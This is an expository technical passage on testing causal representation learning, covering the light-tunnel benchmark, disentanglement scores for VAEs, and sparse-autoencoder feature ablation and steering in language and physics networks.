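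Multiview CRL used inputs from the same software model and split the observations into four "views". The images form one view and depend on all five factors. A second view contains the lamp current and the infrared and visible readings of the two light sensors in front of the second polariser. These measurements depend only on the colours. Each angle sensor forms its own view. When the method compares two views, it should keep the factors they share and discard the rest.

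In the sequence for CITRIS, red and the first polariser's angle drift at random, green moves towards red, and blue moves towards green. The second polariser turns towards the first when blue is brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At each step, there is a 30% chance that the program leaves the process alone. Otherwise, it picks one of the five inputs and sets it to a random value. This is a true do-operation, and the data record which input the program changed.

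### Results on the real device

The table gives averages over five random seeds for contrastive CRL and CITRIS. The last column belongs to a later experiment with simulated observations.

| Method and metric | Ideal | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL: MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL: graph errors | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: mean R² for the assigned factor | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
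| CITRIS: highest R² for another factor | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| CITRIS: mean Spearman for the assigned factor | 1 | 0.230 | 0.245 |
| CITRIS: highest Spearman for another factor | 0 | 0.801 | 0.809 |

The MCC of contrastive CRL, the average correlation between matched factors and units, is above chance. Five units of pure noise would score only about 0.02 on the 6,000 test images, so the units do contain some information about the factors. But the five runs produced very different causal graphs. The graph score also overstates how well the method did, because the experimenters kept as many arrows as the true graph contains, which requires knowing that graph. Each missing arrow then comes with a false one, so 7.6 errors mean nearly four missing arrows and as many false ones. A search over 54 combinations of training settings did not help, and the best average MCC was 0.36.

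CITRIS sorts its units into groups and assigns the groups to factors. To compute the scores, the experimenters trained a network to predict every factor from every group. The groups predicted their assigned factors poorly, but at least one group predicted another factor fairly well. The encoder had therefore extracted some information about that factor but placed it in the wrong group.

The exact CITRIS figures are less certain than their small spread suggests. In the benchmark's own search, runs with the same number of units, batch size and learning rate had an R² of 0.193 for assigned factors and at most 0.207 for others. The search used three seeds instead of five, which hardly explains a drop from 0.620 to 0.207. Both sets of scores are far from success, but the failures differ, because in the search no group predicted any factor well.

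For multiview CRL, a typical setting from the search gives these R² values, with the shared factors in bold:

| Views compared | Red | Green | Blue | First angle | Second angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and lamp sensors | **0.80** | **0.71** | **0.88** | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Images and first angle sensor | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 | **0.30** | 0.08 |
| Images and second angle sensor | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | **0.48** |

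The method recovered the colours fairly well but not the angles. This is surprising, because each angle sensor's reading is almost a straight-line function of the angle, so its encoder only had to copy the reading. When trained with labels, these encoders reached an R² of 0.998.

Each value in the table averages the scores of two encoders, one per view, so it is hard to tell which encoder failed without seeing their separate scores. The 0.48 for the second angle could come from a nearly perfect sensor encoder and an image encoder that learned nothing. The average for the first angle is too low for that explanation, because the sensor encoder scored at most 0.60 unless the image encoder scored below zero.

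### An objection to R²

Yao and colleagues, who include two developers of the multiview method, object to R² as a measure of whether a representation has recovered the right factors. They cite the benchmark in warning that such scores are easy to misread when factors affect one another. Suppose that G_2 = aG_1 + e, where e is independent noise, and that a unit M depends only on G_1. Then

R²(G_2, M) = a²Var(G_1) / (a²Var(G_1) + Var(e)) × R²(G_1, M)

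If G_1 contributes twice as much variance to G_2 as the noise does, a perfect copy of G_1 predicts G_2 with an R² of 0.67, even though the copy contains no information about G_2 beyond what can be inferred from G_1.

The objection may well explain the 0.64 for the second angle in the comparison between images and lamp sensors. Those sensors receive no information about the angles, so their encoder can predict an angle only through its correlation with the colours. Gamella, Bing and Runge acknowledge that this correlation should keep the scores of discarded factors above zero. But the correlation cannot explain the low scores for the angles that the method was supposed to keep, because a unit that had recovered an angle would predict it well however the factors were related.

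### Replacing the real images with simulated ones

To find the causes of failure, Gamella, Bing and Runge repeated the experiments with simulated observations for the same inputs. Physical formulas produced the sensor readings, and a small neural network trained on 108,900 tunnel images produced the pictures. The simulator has no noise, so the same inputs always give the same output. For the sensor behind both polarisers, it multiplies the light of each colour by

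(T_p − T_c) cos²(θ_1 − θ_2) + T_c

where T_p is the share of light that passes when the polarisers are parallel and T_c the share that leaks through when they are at right angles.

Contrastive CRL's MCC improved from 0.285 to 0.891. Gamella, Bing and Runge conclude that the method is highly sensitive to image noise, which its implementation assumes is absent. They suggest that it has to detect the interventions from changes in its units, and that noise hides those changes. This is plausible because the shifts in the data are small.

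The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the simulator also smooths away some of the fine reflections from the polariser frames. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would separate the two explanations. An MCC of 0.891 is also not clear evidence that each unit tracks a single factor, because an encoder that adds half of one independent factor to another gets almost the same score.

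CITRIS and multiview CRL did little better on the simulated data, so noise cannot be the main reason for their failure. Gamella, Bing and Runge call the failure a reproducibility problem. They kept to the original code as far as possible and first ran each method on synthetic data like that in its original paper. The methods stopped working when they were applied to another simple dataset.

They report that preprocessing, network design and training procedures drastically affected some of the methods. Contrastive CRL, for instance, failed whenever the noise in the software causal model had a non-zero mean. Changing ordinary training settings, such as learning rates and batch sizes, made little difference, so someone with new data would have no obvious way to repair a failed run. A shortage of public, documented code also limited the choice of methods.

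### What a pass or a failure would mean

Gamella, Bing and Runge consider only failure on this test informative, because a method that cannot handle this controlled device will probably fail in more complex settings, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. They also limit the test to the relation between factors and observations. Software chose the inputs, so the data cannot be used to test whether real factors follow linear rules or any other assumed causal structure.

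A failure is evidence against a particular implementation trained on a finite dataset, but it does not refute the method's theorems. The polarisers may also be an unusually hard part of the device. When Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann gave causal discovery algorithms the input values directly, two of the algorithms found the strong linear effects of the lamp but did poorly with the polariser angles.

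*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a later benchmark of about 200,000 simulated images and three million video frames, covering 24 scenes that include robots and traffic. It is far more visually varied than the tunnel's data but has no measurements from a physical device. *CIDER-FM* (2026) reuses the tunnel's data for a prediction task in which a model estimates how red light affects the sensor behind the polarisers, without access to either polariser's angle. Neither study shows whether a method can recover the tunnel's five inputs.

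### A sweep on the light tunnel: an illustration

The benchmark's metrics score whole sets of units and do not test whether one unit responds steadily to one factor. A sweep on the same device could test this. The following example is hypothetical, with numbers calculated from Malus' law rather than measured.

An experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Switch off green and blue, and set both polarisers to 0°.
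2. Set red to 0, 51, 102, 153, 204 and 255, and take 100 images at each level.
3. Encode the images, average each unit's output at each level, and compute Spearman's coefficient between level and average.
4. Repeat with the second polariser at other angles.
5. Return the second polariser to 0°, set red to 255, and turn the first polariser from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°.

Step 2 would take about 43 minutes at 20,000 images a day. The benchmark's existing data cannot replace these runs, because the inputs vary together and exact combinations rarely recur. The public simulator could produce the same sweeps, but its images would lack the physical device's noise.

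Suppose one unit gives the lamp's brightness and another gives the amount of light that reaches the camera. Both are scaled from 0 to 1, and the small leak through crossed polarisers is ignored.

| Sweep | Lamp unit | Received-light unit | Spearman for the received-light unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, polarisers parallel | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 |
| Lamp, polarisers 60° apart | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | 1 |
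| First polariser, 0° to 90° | 1 throughout | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 | −1 |
| First polariser, 0° to 180° | 1 throughout | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0 |

Lamp brightness is an ordered factor, and both units pass the check for it. As the polariser turns through 180°, the received-light unit falls and then rises, which is correct because the light does the same. A unit that rose steadily throughout the turn would not track the light. The coefficient of 0 also depends on the range of the sweep, since a polariser has the same effect on light after half a turn.

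Whether the received-light unit is faulty depends on what it is meant to represent. If it is meant to represent the lamp, it fails D1, because turning a polariser changes its output even when the lamp stays the same. With six evenly spaced lamp levels and both polarisers set independently to 0°, 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° or 150°, its IRS is 0.67 for the lamp and 0 for each angle. If it is meant to measure received light, its output should rise steadily with the reading of the sensor behind the polarisers, which the experimenter can check across all the sweeps.

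Averaged response curves would hide the polarisers' influence, just as they hide the influence of both positions on the unit (x − ½)(y − ½). If the second polariser takes those six angles equally often, cos²(θ_1 − θ_2) averages ½ for every angle of the first. The experimenter therefore needs to keep the second polariser fixed during each sweep of the first.

On the real device, overexposure can make a unit level off at high lamp settings if the unit relies on the centre of the image, where the camera saturates first. Noise also matters more when the angle between the polarisers is large. At 60°, each step in lamp brightness changes the received-light unit by 0.05 instead of 0.2. If the noise in its output stayed the same, the experimenter would need 16 times as many images to order the levels with the same confidence.

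## Intervening on the units instead of the factors

In a sweep on the light tunnel, the experimenter changes the lamp and measures a unit. The reverse design is to change the unit and measure the model's output Y, such as the image that a VAE's decoder produces or the next word that a language model predicts. The full chain is G → X → M → Y. The sweep estimates E[M_j | do(G_i = g)], which depends only on the encoder, while the reverse design estimates E[Y | do(M_j = m)], which depends only on the part of the model after the units.

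The results can therefore differ. Consider a VAE with three units and a sweep of the size of a shape:

| Unit | Does a change of size move the unit? | Does a change of the unit alter the drawn size? |
|---|---|---|
| M_1 copies size, and the decoder ignores it | yes | no |
| M_2 copies size, and the decoder uses it | yes | yes |
| M_3 is 0 for every real image, but the decoder enlarges the shape if someone raises it | no | yes |

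M_1 and M_2 both have a perfect IRS and a rank coefficient of 1, so no factor-side test can distinguish them. Naming a unit requires only the sweep, and using it to control the model requires only the edit. An explanation that cites a size unit requires both, because the unit must represent size and the model must use the unit.

### Two scores for a VAE

*On Causally Disentangled Representations* (Reddy, L and Balasubramanian, 2021) proposes one score for the encoder of a VAE and one for the decoder. Both scores start by assigning units to factors. For each factor G_i, the experimenter computes the interventional robustness score of every unit and takes the q best-scoring units as the set A_i, where q is a hyperparameter.

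Unconfoundedness (UC) measures whether different factors use different units. With n factors it is

UC = 1 − (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ_{i<l} |A_i ∩ A_l| / |A_i ∪ A_l|

The fraction is the number of units that two factors share, divided by the number that either uses. The formula averages this fraction over all pairs of factors. If size uses units 1, 2 and 3 and colour uses units 2, 3 and 6, they share two of four units and UC is 0.5. UC is 1 if no units are shared and 0 if all the factors use the same set.

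UC does not measure how well the assigned units follow their factors. If all 64 units of a model were noise and chance decided which one scored best for each factor, two factors would pick the same unit one time in 64, so the expected UC with q = 1 would be 0.98.

Counterfactual generativeness (CG) uses the reverse design. Reddy and colleagues explain it with a picture of a ball: changing the background's units should change only the background, and changing the ball's units should leave the background alone. The calculation for a factor G_i goes as follows:

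1. Encode an image and let the decoder rebuild it. A separately trained classifier gives the probability p that the rebuilt image has the correct value of G_i, such as "cone".
2. Set the units in A_i to values far from their current ones, rebuild the image, and record how much p changes. Call this change own_i.
3. Restore those units, change all the others instead, and record how much p changes. Call this change rest_i.
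4. Average own_i − rest_i over the images and drop the sign. CG is the mean of the results over all factors.

Ideally own_i is 1 and rest_i is 0. Suppose p is 0.9 for "cone" and falls to 0.1 when the shape units change, but only to 0.7 when the other units change. Then own_i is 0.8, rest_i is 0.2, and shape contributes 0.6.

Dropping the sign of own_i − rest_i is a design mistake. Suppose the assigned units hardly affected the drawn shape and the other units controlled it, with own_i at 0.2 and rest_i at 0.8. Shape would still contribute 0.6 to the score, whereas keeping the sign would give −0.6 and show that the assignment was wrong. The score also depends on the classifier, which may misclassify the unusual images that extreme unit values produce.

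### CANDLE and the effect of confounding

Reddy and colleagues built a dataset called CANDLE to test models on confounded factors. Reddy (2021), in *Causality in Neural Networks*, gives the aim as asking counterfactual questions, such as how an image would look if only the object's colour had been different. CANDLE contains 12,546 computer-rendered images of a simple object in front of a photographed scene. Six factors vary:

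| Factor | Levels | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 16 | beach, tunnel, garage and others |
| Object | 5 | cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus |
| Size | 3 | small, medium, large |
| Colour | 5 | red, blue, yellow, purple, orange |
| Angle | 6 | 0° to 90° |
| Light | 3 | left, middle, right |

A complete grid would need 21,600 images, so CANDLE covers at most 58% of the combinations. Its designers left some out to make the scenes plausible. The dataset has no small objects on grassland, no yellow objects on the bridge and no spheres on the skywalk. An added lamp also interacts with the natural light of each photograph, which the labels do not record. Because some combinations never occur, weighting the images cannot fully correct for the confounding.

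Reddy and colleagues tested four types of VAE, now mainly of historical interest, each with and without labels for 10% of the images. On CANDLE with q = 5, UC ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 and CG from 0.21 to 0.28. A version of FactorVAE that also learned from the object's location raised UC to 0.27 but did not improve on the best CG. The models reconstructed the scenes well but often lost the object, and Reddy and colleagues attribute much of the CG score to the scene factor. If the scene factor scored a perfect 1 and CG was 0.25, the other five factors would average only 0.1.

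To isolate the effect of confounding, the study also trained models on a restricted version of dSprites. Squares were always small and at the top left, ellipses medium-sized and in the middle, and hearts large and at the bottom right. Each shape also had its own third of the orientations. The table gives the scores of the models without labels, with q = 1, on the full and the restricted data:

| Model | IRS, full | IRS, restricted | UC, full | UC, restricted | CG, full | CG, restricted |
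|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Across the eight models, counting the versions with labels, confounding lowered UC in seven and CG in seven, while IRS rose in six. The rise in IRS is probably an artefact, because when the data contain fewer combinations, a nuisance factor has fewer chances to move a unit while the main factor stays fixed.

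UC can be high even when CG is low. On the full data, DIP-VAE had a UC of 0.90, meaning that only one of the ten pairs of factors shared a unit, but its CG was 0.04. Its IRS was only 0.12, so the assigned units barely tracked their factors, and the low CG does not prove that the decoder failed to use good units.

In an extreme case, every cylinder was red, every cone green and every cube blue. All four models had an IRS of 0.99, a UC of 0 and a CG of at most 0.04. Reddy and colleagues conclude that IRS may be unsuitable for measuring confounding and that their scores do better. But UC would be 0 here for any encoder, even one with a pure colour unit and a pure shape unit. Each shape has its own colour, so grouping the images by colour is the same as grouping them by shape. Every unit therefore has the same IRS for both factors, and both factors get the same unit.

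The edited images are better evidence. Changing a unit of the β-VAE changed the drawn colour and shape together. IRS was also already 0.99 after ten passes through the training data, when the model still reconstructed images badly. IRS cannot detect this failure because it doesn't use the decoder.

### Sparse autoencoders

The reverse design is now common in research on language models. Inside such a model, each word of the text corresponds to a long list of activations, and a single activation often reflects many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites these activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once:

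h = Σ_j M_j d_j + error

Here h is the list of activations, M_j is the strength of feature j, and d_j is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learned for that feature. The features serve as the units. To ablate a feature, an experimenter subtracts M_j d_j from h and lets the language model continue. To steer with it, the experimenter adds a multiple of d_j to h.

Researchers often choose features that correlate strongly with a behaviour, then edit them to change it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that this can select the wrong features. It distinguishes features whose activity matches the words associated with them from features that make the model produce those words. The second kind was much more effective for steering, while the first was relatively ineffective even when it looked relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise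 found that the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best choice for steering.

### Discovery scores and ablation effects

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured the gap in four language models, each with its own SAE. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to test them. The output was the log probability the model gave to the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

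They compared two predictions of what an edit would do. The first came from a probe, a linear regression of the output on a feature's score at the last word of the prompt. The second came from the gradient, the local slope of the output with respect to every activation, which takes one backward pass through the model to compute. Multiplying the gradient by the edit predicts the effect of a small edit. The table compares both with the actual effects of ablating one feature at a time:

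| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's sign looks less accurate than chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive at the last word, even if ablating it earlier in the prompt has a large effect. Averaging the features over all positions solved only part of the problem. The probe then rarely missed an edit entirely, but its sign was still opposite to the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases.

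The sizes differed even more. For small steering steps, the gradient matched the measured effect almost exactly, while the typical probe coefficient was between 130 and 400 times too large. The gradient became unreliable for larger steps. With a step of one standard deviation of the feature's score, it picked the feature with the strongest steering effect in all 28 combinations of model and task. With a step of five times the feature's maximum activation, it did so in only five. FDFI, the discovery score that Guo and colleagues used, was right in four of the 28 combinations for the small step, and random choice would be right in about three.

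They also ablated whole sets of features on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero when it allowed for variation between tasks. Comparing effect sizes favored the gradient rule, which selects for large effects, and larger effects are not always more useful.

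Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between the two predictions has exactly three parts, which small examples can illustrate.

- **Omitted variables.** Two activations both copy X, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1. The true effect is 0. This is the unused copy M_1 from the start of the section.
- **Curvature.** An activation takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the output is its cube. The regression slope is 1, but the average gradient is 2. Actually adding 1 raises the output by 3 on average, so even the gradient is wrong for so large a step.
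- **Edits that vary between prompts.** A feature has strength 10 in one prompt out of ten, and the output depends on it only there, with a slope of 0.5. Multiplying the average strength by the average slope gives an effect of 0.05. Ablation really lowers the output by 0.5 on average.

The third part matters for SAEs because most features are inactive most of the time. For 17% to 52% of the selected features, depending on the model, this part was larger than the effect calculated from averages.

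A separate theorem shows that, without further assumptions about the model, no statistic computed from ordinary prompts can determine the effect of an edit that pushes the activations in a direction they never take naturally. In the experiments, almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. This is less surprising given that each group had at most eleven prompts, which can reveal at most ten directions among many thousands.

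The paper's opening example uses Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first on FDFI raised this only to 0.353, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. The gradient predicted a change of 0.012 standard deviations for the first feature and 0.224 for the 23rd, close to the measured 0.015 and 0.201.

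Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, under a rule that required the gradient's set to have the larger effect, and they treat it only as an illustration. In the same task, they ablated two sets of ten features for a prompt about Italy. The gradient wrongly predicted that both edits would make "Italian" more likely, but both made it less likely.

Their discovery scores relate a feature to the model's output without setting any factor. A factor sweep would remove the confounding between factors, but in the omitted-variable example it still could not show which activation the model uses, because setting X moves both equally.

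### Editing networks that solve physics equations

*PhysSAE* combines correlations with edits in networks that solve physics equations. Each network takes a position x and a time t and outputs the solution u. The study trained three networks for each of six equations, then used SAEs to rewrite the 128 activations of the last hidden layer as 512 features. It correlated these features with physical quantities such as the solution's slope and curvature, which were computed from independent solutions because correlations with the network's own output would be partly automatic.

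The strongest correlation for each equation averaged between 0.68 and 0.94, always more than ten standard deviations above the shuffled baseline. But shuffling the grid points destroys the smoothness that the solutions and most features share, so almost any smooth feature would beat this baseline. A fairer baseline would shift or distort the maps while keeping them smooth.

The highest correlation, 0.95, was with x − 30t, the quantity that determines the solution of a fast convection equation. It came from a network whose solution had an error of 95%. *PhysSAE* suggests that the network had learned the equation's basic structure without solving it. But the feature may just encode time, which is a simpler explanation because time is one of the network's inputs. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, x − 30t has a correlation of −0.998 with t.

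The experimenters then edited the best-matching features at strengths s of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, where 1 removes the feature completely. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, with weights w, so the change is

Δu = s × M_k × (w · d_k)

Doubling the strength always doubles the change. This is true of every feature, including a meaningless one, so measuring it can only check the program for errors. It also reveals nothing about how the feature responds to a factor, because s scales the feature's current value while the factor stays where it was. For example, let M = (x − ½)² and w · d = 2:

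| Position x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit M | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Change in output, s = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Change in output, s = 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

At each position the change is exactly proportional to s, but across positions the unit falls and then rises, so it violates D2. Testing monotonicity requires varying x and reading M.

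The formula also implies that, for a network with a single output, the map of changes is the map of the feature's activity multiplied by a constant, w · d_k. *PhysSAE* presents the match between the two maps as causal evidence beyond correlation, but they must match whenever the constant is not zero. The ablation adds only the value of this constant, which measures how strongly the output depends on the feature.

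The study's control results are also weaker than its text suggests. The study compared each best-matching feature with ten others of similar average activity and measured how much of the domain contained 80% of the change. By the paper's definition, a negative difference means the best-matching feature has the more concentrated effect, yet the text treats positive values as successes. The difference was negative for two equations and positive for four. The SAE's effects were more concentrated than those of two standard methods for all six equations, but a simpler linear dictionary did better than the SAE for three.

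### Setting a known factor and reading the features

Synthetic activations are the closest equivalent to dSprites for SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations as sums of known features and lets the experimenter control how often each feature occurs, how features correlate, and which features occur only when a more general one does. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 true features. One of its scores matches each SAE feature with the true feature it correlates with best, then measures how closely the two match in when they are active. An SAE feature that is active at the right times but weakens as the true one strengthens would get a perfect score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) hides 3,200 features in 100 activations and compares the directions of the true and learned features, which also doesn't test how the learned features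 respond as the true ones strengthen. The experimenter controls the true features in both designs, so one could add a sweep that raises a single feature step by step.

In text, it is harder to change one factor alone. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instructs a language model to rewrite a document so that one described feature of style disappears while the meaning, length and tone stay the same. This approximates an intervention on the factor, but how closely depends on how well the model follows the instruction. Measuring a few properties that should not have changed would help catch bad rewrites.

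In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined both directions with known concepts in text, including sentiment and tense. Features typically responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. But steering with a single feature often affected several concepts, even in idealised settings. A feature can therefore come close to satisfying D1 and still be a poor way to control a single concept. One possible reason is that an SAE detects a feature with one set of weights and writes it back with another, d_j, so the detection weights can ignore tense even when adding d_j changes it.

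The AI company Anthropic ran a simple factor sweep on what it calls emotion vectors, directions in a language model's activations that correspond to emotions. In one set of prompts, a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice, with only the dose changing between prompts. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, activation just before the model's reply increased for the "afraid" vector and decreased for the "calm" vector. This is evidence of a steady response to the dose. Changing a harmless number in the same prompt would test whether the vectors respond to danger or to large numbers in general.

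The dose sweep alone does not show whether the vector affects the advice. An experimenter could repeat the sweep with the "afraid" vector removed and check whether the advice depends less on the dose. If it does, the model uses the vector to respond to the dose. If the dependence is unchanged, the vector may be unused, or another part of the model may carry the same information, as M_2 would if someone removed M_1.
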